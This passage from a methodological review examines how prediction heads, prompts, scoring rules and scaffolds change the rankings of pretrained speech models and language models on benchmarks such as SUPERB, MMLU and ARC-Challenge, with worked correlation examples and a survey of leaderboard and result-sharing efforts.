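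The five submissions came from only three teams, compared with 12 models in the 2023 challenge. This is weak evidence about how much SUPERB still matters to people who build new speech models, since they can report its scores without entering a challenge. Readers of the 2025 results who want to compare pretrained models have to turn to the entrants' own experiments. *Improving Multilingual Speech Models on ML-SUPERB 2.0* (2025), by the runners-up, tests MMS and two other models both frozen and fine-tuned. A one-billion-parameter version of MMS performed best, particularly when the team fine-tuned its middle layers or used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights.

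## Changing SUPERB's prediction heads changes the ranking

SUPERB's ranking of speech models hardly changed when its organisers varied the size of some prediction heads. In *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking*, Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues (2023) replaced the heads with different kinds of network, and the ranking changed on most tasks.

### Two heads for each task

For a pretrained model φ and a task T, Zaiem and colleagues describe SUPERB's result as

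min E(h ∘ φ), over all heads h in H_T

Here h ∘ φ is the model with the head on top, E is the error rate on the test set, and H_T is the one type of head that SUPERB's organisers chose for the task, such as a linear classifier. (The minimum is an idealisation, because training minimises the error on the training data.) Someone choosing a model for a product would rather know

min E(h ∘ φ), over all heads h of any type that stay within a size limit C

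Computing the second quantity is infeasible because it would require training every known type of head on every model and task. Zaiem and colleagues therefore asked whether ranking models by the first quantity at least gives the same order when the head changes.

They tested nine frozen models from the SUPERB leaderboard: the base and large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and data2vec, plus the small DistilHuBERT. The first set of heads copied SUPERB's. Two tasks, speech recognition on LibriSpeech and speaker verification, also used SUPERB's exact data. On these, the models' scores had Pearson correlations of 0.99 and 0.97 with their leaderboard scores, so the copy was good. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line.

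Most of the second set of prediction heads came from specialised systems. Conformer and ContextNet are strong speech recognisers, and ECAPA-TDNN was designed for speaker verification. The last column compares the rankings under the two heads.

| Task | First head (as in SUPERB) | Second head | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, LibriSpeech | recurrent network | Conformer | 0.97 |
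| Speaker verification | x-vector network | ECAPA-TDNN | 0.75 |
| Intent classification | linear | recurrent network | 0.66 |
| Speech recognition, Welsh | recurrent network | small two-layer network | 0.62 |
| Speech recognition, spontaneous English | recurrent network | ContextNet | 0.56 |
| Emotion recognition | linear | ECAPA-TDNN | 0.22 |
| Speech recognition, Basque | recurrent network | small two-layer network | 0.15 |

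The lowest correlation overstates the problem. The second head used for Basque and Welsh is about a twentieth of the size of the first, and it raised the average word error rate on Basque from 45% to 69%, so nobody would choose it. Much of the disagreement also comes from one model, the large wav2vec 2.0, which fell from first place to last. Without it, the Basque correlation would be 0.64.

On Buckeye, a collection of spontaneous English conversations, replacing SUPERB's type of head with ContextNet lowered the error rates of all four HuBERT and WavLM models by 12 to 15 points and raised those of the other five models. WavLM Large moved from fourth place to first. HuBERT and WavLM learn from similar pretext tasks, so a head can apparently suit one way of pretraining better than another.

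### Why LibriSpeech is different

On LibriSpeech, the order hardly changed with the Conformer head, and a third test with ContextNet gave a rank correlation of 0.98. Zaiem and colleagues suspect that the models are biased towards this dataset, because developers routinely include it in the pretraining data and test new models on it. Their earlier conference paper, *Speech Self-Supervised Representation Benchmarking*, suggests that the models may be overfitting to it. Yang and colleagues, who run SUPERB, note that the original papers on wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and data2vec evaluated the models only on speech recognition.

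The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. LibriSpeech also provided 100 hours of transcribed speech for training the heads, while the other three recognition tasks had between 9 and 16 hours. The LibriSpeech scores also fall into clearly separated groups. With the first head, the large models have error rates between 3.1% and 3.7%, the base models between 5.3% and 6.2%, and DistilHuBERT 14.0%, so a new head would have to change a model's error rate substantially to move it into another group. A test with 100 hours of speech absent from every model's pretraining data would help separate these explanations.

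### The rank correlation for emotion recognition

The emotion task is to label a recording as neutral, happy, sad or angry. The table ranks the nine models by accuracy with each head, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

| | Linear head, % | Rank | ECAPA-TDNN head, % | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM Large | 75.3 | 1 | 77.4 | 2 | 1 |
| HuBERT Large | 71.3 | 2 | 71.5 | 7 | 25 |
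| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 69.3 | 3 | 68.4 | 9 | 36 |
| HuBERT Base | 67.5 | 4 | 78.2 | 1 | 9 |
| WavLM Base+ | 67.1 | 5 | 72.6 | 4 | 1 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 66.4 | 6 | 73.2 | 3 | 9 |
| DistilHuBERT | 65.0 | 7 | 72.4 | 5 | 4 |
| data2vec Large | 64.1 | 8 | 71.3 | 8 | 0 |
| data2vec Base | 63.0 | 9 | 72.0 | 6 | 9 |

The values of d² add up to 94. With n = 9 models and no ties, Spearman's formula for rank correlation gives

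ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 · 94) / (9 · 80) = 1 − 564/720 ≈ 0.22

Zaiem and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.34 and a Pearson correlation of 0.22 for this task. Calculating the Pearson correlation from the same scores gives 0.34, so they evidently swapped the two labels. The rankings therefore agree even less than they reported, which slightly strengthens their case.

Nine models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. If the two rankings were unrelated, chance would produce correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.35, so 0.22 is compatible with either no agreement or moderate agreement. Six of the nine models are within two points of each other with the ECAPA-TDNN head, and their order could easily change if the experiment were repeated. Larger changes are harder to attribute to chance, such as HuBERT Large leading HuBERT Base by 3.8 points with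 the linear head but trailing it by 6.7 with the ECAPA-TDNN head.

This is partly because the two heads use different layers. Both receive a weighted sum of all layers, but the linear head, which first averages the recording over time, learned to put nearly all the weight on a few late layers. The ECAPA-TDNN head spread the weight more widely. Zaiem and colleagues then trained each head with the layer weights fixed at the values the other had learned.

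| Emotion accuracy, mean of four models, in % | Linear head's layer weights | ECAPA-TDNN's layer weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| ECAPA-TDNN head | 68.6 | 73.4 |

The stronger head gained almost six points with its own layer weights, but only about one with the linear head's. The linear head gained nothing from the wider spread of weights. The pretrained models therefore contained useful information about emotion in layers that a linear head could not use.

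### Do small heads favour large models?

Zaiem and colleagues also argue that SUPERB's simple heads give large models an advantage and may have encouraged developers to build models bigger than necessary. A simple head leaves more of the processing to the pretrained model, and a large model can do more of it. They write in the longer paper that the large versions "consistently outperform" the base ones with the first set of heads, but the conference paper's wording, "almost always", is correct.

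| Pairs, out of four, in which the large version is better | First head | Second head |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, LibriSpeech | 4 | 4 |
| Speech recognition, Welsh | 4 | 3 |
| Speech recognition, Basque | 4 | 3 |
| Speech recognition, spontaneous English | 3 | 3 |
| Speaker verification | 2 | 1 |
| Emotion recognition | 4 | 1 |
| Intent classification | 4 | 4 |
| Total, out of 28 | 25 | 19 |

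Speaker verification is the main exception. Even with SUPERB's x-vector head, the base versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT have lower error rates than the large versions (5.29% against 5.69% for wav2vec 2.0, and 4.50% against 5.20% for HuBERT).

The second head has more parameters than the first on only three tasks: speaker verification, emotion recognition and intent classification. On those, the large versions won ten of twelve comparisons against the base versions with the smaller heads, but only six of twelve with the larger ones. Where they still won, their lead shrank. On intent classification, the average gap fell from 14.2 points to 3.3. The large models made 33% fewer errors than the base models with the linear head but only 15% fewer with the recurrent one, so the gap didn't shrink just because all the scores came closer to 100%.

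Most of these pairs differ in training data as well as size. The large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and data2vec were trained on 60,000 hours of audio, compared with 960 for the base versions. WavLM Base+ and WavLM Large were trained on the same 94,000 hours, so they offer a cleaner comparison. With a better head, WavLM Large's lead shrank from 20.9 to 4.6 points on intent classification and from 8.2 to 4.8 on emotion recognition, and it disappeared on speaker verification. The smaller model was not clearly ahead on any of the three tasks.

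With the ECAPA-TDNN head, DistilHuBERT verified speakers slightly better than WavLM Large did with SUPERB's head, even though DistilHuBERT has only 23.5 million parameters to WavLM Large's 317 million. It also needed about a fifth of the computation, 249 billion operations per batch of eight recordings compared with 1.2 trillion.

| Speaker verification error, in % | x-vector head (as in SUPERB) | ECAPA-TDNN head |
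|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram, no pretrained model | 9.28 | 3.41 |
| DistilHuBERT | 9.10 | 2.85 |
| WavLM Large | 2.98 | 1.77 |

Comparing the two complete systems, at 2.85% and 2.98%, is useful for someone building a lightweight speaker-verification system. It doesn't show that DistilHuBERT is the better pretrained model, because WavLM Large leads with either head. Most of the improvement comes from ECAPA-TDNN, which reaches 3.41% on a plain spectrogram, better than two of the nine pretrained models with the same head.

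Small heads are usually defended on the grounds that scores from a powerful head reflect the head's ability instead of the model's. The speaker verification results give this argument some support. On the other tasks, the pretrained models beat the spectrogram with both heads, except that DistilHuBERT with the Conformer head got 15.0% of words wrong on LibriSpeech, compared with 8.9% for the spectrogram. Zaiem and colleagues also tested whether larger heads overfit to their training data, by applying them to new datasets without further training. On a collection of emotional speech in languages other than English, three models averaged 32% accuracy with ECAPA-TDNN and 21% with the linear head. Both scores are poor, since guessing among four emotions gives about 25%, but there is no sign that the larger head generalised worse.

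### The organisers' reply

Yang and colleagues accepted the main finding. They wrote that their results compare models only "in our specific setting", and advised readers to test models with very similar scores on more data and under other conditions rather than rank them. They agreed that it would be more thorough to use several heads per task and report the best or average result, or to fine-tune every model in full, but called both options "computationally infeasible".

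The advice on close scores is sound, but it doesn't apply to many of the reversals, because the gap between the models was large with one of the heads. On intent classification, for example, WavLM Base+ trails data2vec Large by 11.9 points with the linear head but leads it by 1.3 points with the recurrent head.

The argument about compute is stronger. SUPERB searches over seven learning rates, so training one set of heads for 33 models and 14 tasks (the fifteenth trains no head) takes more than 3,000 runs, and a second set would double that. Even the standard benchmark is a burden for some groups. *Speech-FT* (2025) says the full set of tasks requires a lot of compute and relies mainly on MiniSUPERB, a smaller selection meant to give similar results.

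But "infeasible" is too strong a word for a partial solution. Trying a second head on only the four leading models would take about 400 runs. Zaiem and colleagues' results also suggest a way to choose heads that takes less computation. On six of their seven tasks, the same head was better for at least eight of the nine models, so the organisers could identify it by testing a few models and then use it for all of them. Each task would still have only one head, and another head might change the order again, but models would no longer be ranked by a head that nobody would use in practice.

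The organisers had also offered two tracks in which entrants could choose their own heads, one of them with a size limit. As of 2023, neither track had received a submission.

### Other layer combinations and stronger heads

The way a benchmark combines a model's layers can change the result even when the prediction head stays the same. In *Interface Design for Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Shih and Harwath (2024) replaced SUPERB's weighted sum of layers with a small convolutional network that runs across the layers. HuBERT Base's phoneme error rate fell from 5.41% to 3.07%, below the 3.53% that HuBERT Large reached with the weighted sum. HuBERT Large also improved, to 1.76%, and the five models they tested kept the same order on that task.

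On identifying languages, the order changed a great deal.

| Languages identified, in % | Weighted sum | Convolution across layers |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT Base | 84.6 | 81.7 |
| WavLM Base | 84.1 | 67.9 |
| XLSR-53 | 76.6 | 80.4 |
| WavLM Large | 71.7 | 90.6 |
| HuBERT Large | 64.4 | 89.2 |

The rank correlation between the columns is −0.6. Here the more powerful method helped the large models, the opposite of what Zaiem and colleagues would predict. Shih and Harwath argue that a weighted sum adds up unrelated features from different layers, which loses more information in models with more layers. Simple evaluation methods can therefore underrate large models as well as overrate them.

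Arora, Pasad and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models for Spoken Language Understanding*, compared three procedures: a frozen model with a light head, a frozen model with a large 18-layer head, and fine-tuning with a light head. They tested three self-supervised models, as well as Whisper and OWSM, which learned from transcribed speech. WavLM was the best of the five at finding names in speech under all three procedures. On judging a speaker's sentiment, Whisper came first with the light head (49.6) and last with the large one (51.0), while wav2vec 2.0 rose from last (40.6) to first (53.3).

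The range of sentiment scores also shrank from 9.0 points to 2.3, so the new order may mean little. Yang and colleagues' advice works well here. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) concludes that the choice of a frozen model probably matters less as the head gets larger.

Strong heads can be slow to run. ECAPA-TDNN added a negligible amount of computation to Zaiem and colleagues' systems, but Arora and colleagues' large head made predictions take more than 2.5 times as long. Arora and colleagues also skipped fine-tuning on two tasks because it exceeded their budget. Shi and colleagues cited both studies as reasons for allowing several heads in ML-SUPERB 2.0.

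### Fine-tuning or no head at all

Full fine-tuning, the other remedy that Yang and colleagues mention, can also be done in different ways. *Rethinking Speech Foundation Model Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied eight fine-tuning recipes to nine versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM on three SUPERB tasks. The recipes differ in which layers feed the head and how much of the model stays frozen.

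| Speakers identified, in % | Last layer, early layers frozen | Fourth-last layer, only the audio front end frozen |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT Base | 83.5 | 87.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 78.3 | 0.06 |
| WavLM Base | 50.3 | 71.5 |

wav2vec 2.0 is far ahead of WavLM with the first recipe, but its training failed with the second. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the failed run from a different random starting point, it reached 62.4%. They used SUPERB's standard settings throughout, so searching for each model's learning rate separately might have prevented some of the failures. The experiments took about 10,000 GPU-hours, roughly 28 for each of 360 runs. At that rate, fine-tuning 33 models on 14 tasks would take about 13,000 GPU-hours with a single recipe and no learning-rate search, which supports Yang and colleagues' point about how much compute this requires.

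Researchers have also tried to avoid the problem by testing representations without training a head. An ABX test takes three snippets of speech, two of which contain the same sounds, and checks whether the model gives those two the most similar representations. Zaiem and colleagues compared such a test with their ContextNet results on spontaneous English. They report a rank correlation of 0.48, though the ranks they published give 0.37. A similar test for speakers had a correlation of about zero with speaker verification.

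*Towards Automatic Assessment of Self-Supervised Speech Models using Rank* (2024) examined another measure, which estimates how many independent dimensions a representation uses. Among versions of HuBERT, it tracked performance within a given layer but could not identify the best layer for a task. Tests that train no new head can also rank models differently from SUPERB. In *GSLM2* (2026), DinoSR has a phoneme error rate of 3.66% on SUPERB, ahead of SpidR 2.0 (4.34%) and SpidR (5.17%), but a test without a new head reverses the order. The paper suggests that SpidR's pretraining may make phonetic information easy to read through the model's own output layers but harder for a new head to use.

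None of these alternatives has replaced SUPERB's original procedure. *OLIVE* (2026) evaluates a new model with one lightweight head per task, and *SPEAR* (2025) reports that its large speech model beats WavLM Large on 12 of SUPERB's 15 tasks. SPEAR's model and WavLM Large are similar in size and were trained on the same audio, so the comparison avoids two common confounders. Based on Zaiem and colleagues' correlations, SPEAR's lead in LibriSpeech recognition would probably hold with a different head, while its lead in emotion recognition most needs to be checked with one.

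## Large language models: one benchmark name, several procedures

Large language models are also self-supervised, since they learn in pretraining to predict the next token of ordinary text. Most developers then train them further to follow instructions. Evaluators usually write a prompt, the text the model receives, instead of training a prediction head. They also choose a scoring rule, which turns the model's output into an answer they can mark. In the formula S(φ, D, p, h, b, m), the prompt and the scoring rule replace the head h. Both are easy to change, and papers often describe them only in part.

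### How many models had taken the same tests

Two models must be evaluated on the same test before differences in procedure matter, and in 2022 many had not been. For *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) chose 16 core scenarios, each combining a task, a kind of text and a language, such as summarising English news articles. In earlier publications, they found results for the average model on 17.9% of these scenarios. After they ran 30 models themselves, the average rose to 96.0%, and the remaining gaps were due to technical problems with particular models.

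Thirty models and 16 scenarios make a grid of 480 cells, so the two percentages correspond to about 86 filled cells before HELM and 461 after. The original papers on Google's T5 and on a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic had no dataset in common, and Liang and colleagues found no public results for several models.

The 17.9% figure overstates how many results readers could compare, because a cell counted as filled if anyone had ever tested the model on that scenario, under any conditions. On HellaSwag, a task of choosing the most likely continuation of a text, T5's result from fine-tuning and GPT-3's result from prompting both counted. The figure also depends on which 16 scenarios the group picked. Many models had results on HellaSwag, but several other scenarios had no results for any of the models. A list of popular datasets would have given a much higher starting figure, so 17.9%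 is not an estimate of how much language-model evaluations overlapped in general.

The 96.0% is more informative because every model received the same simple prompts with the same number of solved examples, normally five. Liang and colleagues warn that a model that does badly with their prompts may do well with others. In their analysis, changing prompt details could raise one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30% to 80%. The ranking also compares finished products. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model, and Anthropic's model was in the top three despite being a tenth of the size of one rival. Apart from some smaller OpenAI models, these were the only two whose developers had trained them to follow instructions, so their lead is weak evidence about pretraining.

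The whole evaluation, which also included 26 more specialised scenarios, took 4,939 runs, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 GPU-hours for the open ones.

### One question, three ways to mark it

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available language models run by the company Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B had a far lower MMLU score there than in Meta's own paper. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the discrepancy to different implementations of the benchmark. Meta had adapted the script that MMLU's creators published, while the leaderboard used the Evaluation Harness, a toolkit from the non-profit lab EleutherAI. HELM had a third implementation.

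All three programs show the model five solved examples and then a question with four lettered options. They differ in how they decide what the model has answered:

- The original script looks at the probabilities of the four letters as the next token and takes the highest.
- HELM's program lets the model write, and marks the answer as correct only if the text is the right letter.
- The harness, as it stood in January 2023, computed the probability of each full answer, meaning the letter followed by the text of the option.

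Suppose the question is what hummingbirds mostly eat, and the right answer is A. The probabilities here are invented.

| | A. nectar and small insects | B. fish | C. acorns | D. grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the letter | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Probability of the option's text after its letter | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability of the full answer | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

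The remaining 0.35 in the first row is the probability of the word "They", which would begin a sentence. Under the original script's rule, the model picks A and gets the point. Under HELM's rule, it writes "They" and gets no point. Under the harness's rule, it picks B, because the text of answer A is longer and each extra word lowers its total probability. An evaluator can correct for length by dividing the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens. If each letter and each word is one token, that gives −0.38 for A and −0.86 for B, so the model picks A again.

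Hugging Face ran all three programs on eight models.

| MMLU accuracy, in % | Letters (original script) | Generated text (HELM) | Full answers (harness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
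| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA-65B leads Falcon-40B by 7.8 points with the original script but trails it by 3.9 with the harness. The standard error of a score is about 0.4 points with this many questions, so chance doesn't explain the reversal. Comparing LLaMA-65B's score from the original script with Falcon-40B's from the harness gives LLaMA-65B a lead of 10.9 points, more than it has with any of the three programs. The rank correlation between the first and last columns is still 0.79, mainly because the models range from very weak to fairly strong.

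Scoring full answers instead of letters lowers LLaMA-65B's score by almost 15 points and raises Falcon-7B's by nearly 10, so no fixed correction would convert one column into another. The three weakest models score close to the 25% expected from guessing when they have to choose a letter, but clearly above it when the program scores full answers.

The harness also used a different prompt, which left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices". Hugging Face didn't vary the prompt and the scoring rule separately, so its figures don't show how much each contributed to the differences in scores. The original script and HELM use nearly the same prompt with different scoring rules, and their scores agree to within 2.4 points on every model. With five solved examples to copy, models evidently seldom wrote anything but a letter.

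Hugging Face did not name a best method. It considered choosing the program with the highest average score, but worried that comparing only the four letters might help weak models too much. Its table shows little sign of that, since the four weakest models average 28.4% with the original script and 28.7% with HELM's. A more practical objection is that companies selling access to their models often don't reveal the probabilities. Contributors eventually changed the harness to match the original script, and Hugging Face began re-scoring the whole leaderboard.

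That settled how to run MMLU on only one leaderboard. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticized developers for still reporting MMLU scores from non-standard prompts, citing Google's announcement of Gemini Ultra. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, differences of up to 20 points between nominally identical evaluations are not uncommon.

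### Defaults in the Evaluation Harness

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains the approach of the harness's developers. They leave the choice of benchmarks to the user and supply a default prompt and scoring rule for each task, which the user can change by editing a configuration file. Publishing that file and the version of the harness specifies most of the procedure. The software also reports a standard error by default, which few papers otherwise included.

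They use ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, to show why the defaults matter. In the cloze format, the model never sees the list of options, and the program compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer texts. In the lettered format, the model sees all the options and chooses a letter, as in MMLU.

| ARC-Challenge accuracy without solved examples, in % | Cloze | Lettered |
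|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0 | 26.6 |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2 | 25.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 | 72.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7 | 81.3 |

Mistral-7B leads Falcon-7B by 10 points in one format and by 46 in the other. Biderman and colleagues read GPT-NeoX's answers and found that the model failed to follow the lettered format. They write that if that format had been the standard in 2020, researchers might have concluded that the model's training data was worthless and wasted many hours of work and computing time on the wrong problem.

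To choose a default, they first look for a procedure that the people who train language models agree on, then for an unambiguous official implementation, then for a procedure that the people who evaluate models agree on. If none of these exists, they pick the common version they prefer. They put model developers first because developers are the hardest group to persuade to change, and because some don't release their models, so the only way to compare against their published scores is to copy the procedure they used.

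But this is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same paper, which calls evaluations "advertisements" and says that developers in effect grade their own homework. Deferring to developers gives the people with the most to gain some influence over the rules. The damage is limited as long as everyone runs the same default, because a prompt that inflates one model's score then inflates its rivals' scores too, though not necessarily by the same amount.

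Biderman and colleagues report that people fine-tuned models to fit the default separator tokens in particular versions of the harness, which raised the models' position on the Open LLM Leaderboard without making them more capable.

### OLMES: one written procedure

The Allen Institute for AI went further and wrote a complete evaluation procedure. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, first collected published ARC-Challenge scores. The Open LLM Leaderboard and Meta's description of Llama 3 both used 25 solved examples, but the leaderboard used the cloze format and Meta used lettered options.

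| ARC-Challenge accuracy, in % | Open LLM Leaderboard | Meta | OLMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53.1 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 59.4 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.2 | 78.6 | 79.3 |

Llama-3-8B is level with Llama-2-13B on the leaderboard but 11 points better by Meta's figures. A paper could report scores from either source as "25-shot ARC-Challenge".

OLMES covers ten multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. It is stricter than the harness on most of the choices that had caused trouble.

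| | Evaluation Harness | OLMES |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | whichever the user wants | ten multiple-choice sets |
| Prompt | a default that users can edit | exact wording |
| Solved examples | set in the task's configuration | the same five, picked by hand |
| Format of the options | set in the task's configuration | both formats, and the better score counts |
| MMLU average | over all questions | over the 57 subjects |

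For the cloze format, Gu and colleagues also had to decide how to correct for the length and rarity of an answer. The usual choices for an answer a to a question q are

- no correction: ln P(a | q)
- length: ln P(a | q) / (number of tokens or characters in a)
- rarity: ln [P(a | q) / P(a | "Answer:")]

The last of these divides by the probability the model assigns to the answer without seeing the question, so that an unusual phrase such as "whirlpool bath" isn't penalized relative to "bathtub". Gu and colleagues tried four rules on 15 models and fixed one for each benchmark. On every benchmark, the chosen rule was on average within about a point of the best rule for each model, so using the same rule for all models loses little.

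The rule about formats matters more, because counting the better of a model's lettered and cloze scores lets evaluators put weak and strong models in one table. The MMLU score of OLMo-7B, one of the institute's own models, stayed at chance level in the lettered format until the model had trained on about 400 billion tokens, although its cloze score was already rising. The cloze format is misleading for strong models. Llama-3-70B gets 93.7% of ARC-Challenge right with lettered options and only 69.0% without them.

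However, neighbouring rows can come from different formats. OLMES scores Llama-2-7B by cloze and Llama-2-13B by letters, and reports a 13-point gap between them. The gap was 6 points in the leaderboard's cloze format and 14 in Meta's lettered format. The OLMES figure fairly compares what each model can do in the format that suits it, but some of the 13 points reflect the larger model's ability to handle a list of options. Training every model on the task before the test would be another way to remove such differences.

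The harness and OLMES differ in how they average MMLU scores. Biderman and colleagues consider it correct to average over all questions and say the choice changes results by several points. Gu and colleagues average over subjects, so that small subjects count as much as large ones, and say this usually makes little difference. OLMES was limited to models without instruction training and to multiple-choice questions, which leaves out written answers and step-by-step reasoning.

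### The end of the Open LLM Leaderboard

For nearly two years, the Open LLM Leaderboard evaluated open language models centrally, as SUPERB's hidden-set track did for speech models. Developers submitted a model, and Hugging Face ran the same version of the harness on its own computers. In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced the original benchmarks with six harder ones. Its *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that models had reached the human baseline on MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC, and that some newer models showed signs of contamination.

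Central control let Hugging Face correct a scoring error across a whole leaderboard, which nobody could have done at once if the scores had come from thousands of separate papers. According to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, the program that marked a set of hard mathematics problems had been rejecting correct answers because of their formatting. When Hugging Face re-evaluated all 3,751 submissions in February 2025, the average score on those problems rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

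The leaderboard closed a month later, after evaluating more than 11,000 models. In a post on Hugging Face's site on 14 March, burtenshaw called it "retired" and pointed readers to specialised leaderboards run by other groups, starting with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. The post's stated reason was that sharing the work is more sustainable than relying on one company to evaluate every model. One commenter objected that independent developers now had nowhere to compare their models with others. The objection has some force, because several leaderboards with different entrants and rules don't provide a single comparison.

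### Sharing results in a common format

Two projects launched in February 2026 try to collect scores from many evaluators instead of relying on one. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) describes the first, which lets a benchmark's page on Hugging Face host its own leaderboard. The leaderboard gathers scores automatically from individual model pages and keeps a history of changes.

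The other is Every Eval Ever, the source of the 31 result formats and the perplexity example. Batzner and colleagues designed a standard record for an evaluation result, with fields for who ran the test, whether that was the model's developer, how they accessed the model and which settings they used. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks. A guide from the EvalEval Coalition, which runs Every Eval Ever, explains how contributors can send a score to Community Evals with a link back to the full record.

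When results conflict, the database keeps both. LLaMA-65B has MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8, each with its own description. This is honest, but readers must decide which scores are comparable, often without the information they need. The platform that ran the model is recorded for only 2% of the results. The designers accepted incomplete records because a stricter standard would have excluded most existing results.

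Full records of a model's answers are more useful than an average score because they can reveal faults that the average would hide. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the answers question by question. On one reasoning benchmark, the official files for a model called Pythia contained empty answers, all marked wrong. In the rerun, Pythia did produce answers, and its score was low but above zero.

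In newer evaluations, a ranking can also change with the scaffold, the software that gives a language model tools and manages its steps when it works as an agent. Batzner and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard with two scaffolds. Switching to the Claude Code scaffold substantially raised the accuracy of one version and lowered that of the other, so a scaffold, like a prediction head, can suit one model better than another.

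### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Statisticians who design school examinations have long compared pupils who sat different papers. Their method, item response theory, estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the pupils together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to whole benchmarks. Their model of the score that model m gets on benchmark b is

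score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Two models without a shared benchmark can be compared through a third model that has scores on both of their benchmarks. In an invented example with every slope equal to 1, model P scores 73% on an easy benchmark, model R scores 50% on a hard one, and model Q scores 50% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. Q's capability equals the easy benchmark's difficulty because Q scores 50% on it. P is one unit higher, since σ(1) ≈ 0.73. The hard benchmark's difficulty is one unit above Q's capability, since σ(−1) ≈ 0.27, and R's capability equals that difficulty because R scores 50%. P and R are therefore equally capable, at one unit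 above Q.

This comparison depends entirely on Q and on the assumption that one number describes what a model can do. Suppose the hard benchmark tests programming, and Q is one unit better at programming than at other tasks because its developers concentrated on code. The benchmark then looks one unit easier than it is, and the estimate of R's capability is one unit too low. When many models link each pair of benchmarks, such errors partly cancel, unless those models all share the same bias.

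Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is false but defend it as a useful simplification. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula accounted for 71% of the variation on average. The errors followed a pattern, with several Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. The scale is therefore a reasonable guide to large differences in general capability, but it is poorly suited to choosing between two close models for a particular job.

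Three of the paper's five researchers work at the research group Epoch AI, which maintains a continuously updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combined 41 benchmarks in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and has separate scales for mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a scale that fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Scores outside that range reveal little, because very different models can all get nearly everything right or wrong. Each capability estimate has a 90% interval, which earlier tables of raw scores seldom included.

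The interval doesn't cover every source of error. The result depends on the choice of benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. The method also has terms only for the model and the benchmark, not for the evaluation procedure. Epoch runs some evaluations itself in a consistent way but takes others from outside sources, where prompts and scaffolds vary.

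LLaMA-65B's two MMLU scores, 63.7% and 48.8%, correspond to capabilities 0.61 units apart on a benchmark with a slope of 1 in the original paper's units. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year, so an unrecorded change of scoring rule could shift one of a model's scores by as much as a year of progress. The effect on the model's overall position would be smaller, since it rests on several benchmarks. Epoch AI plans to build infrastructure for comparing scores "in an apples-to-apples way".

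## Newer fields repeat the problem: graph, brain-signal and robot models

Researchers who pretrain models for graphs, brain signals and robots have more recently run into incompatible tests. Most of the shared tests in these fields date from 2025 and 2026.

### Graphs: one network, five ways to pretrain it

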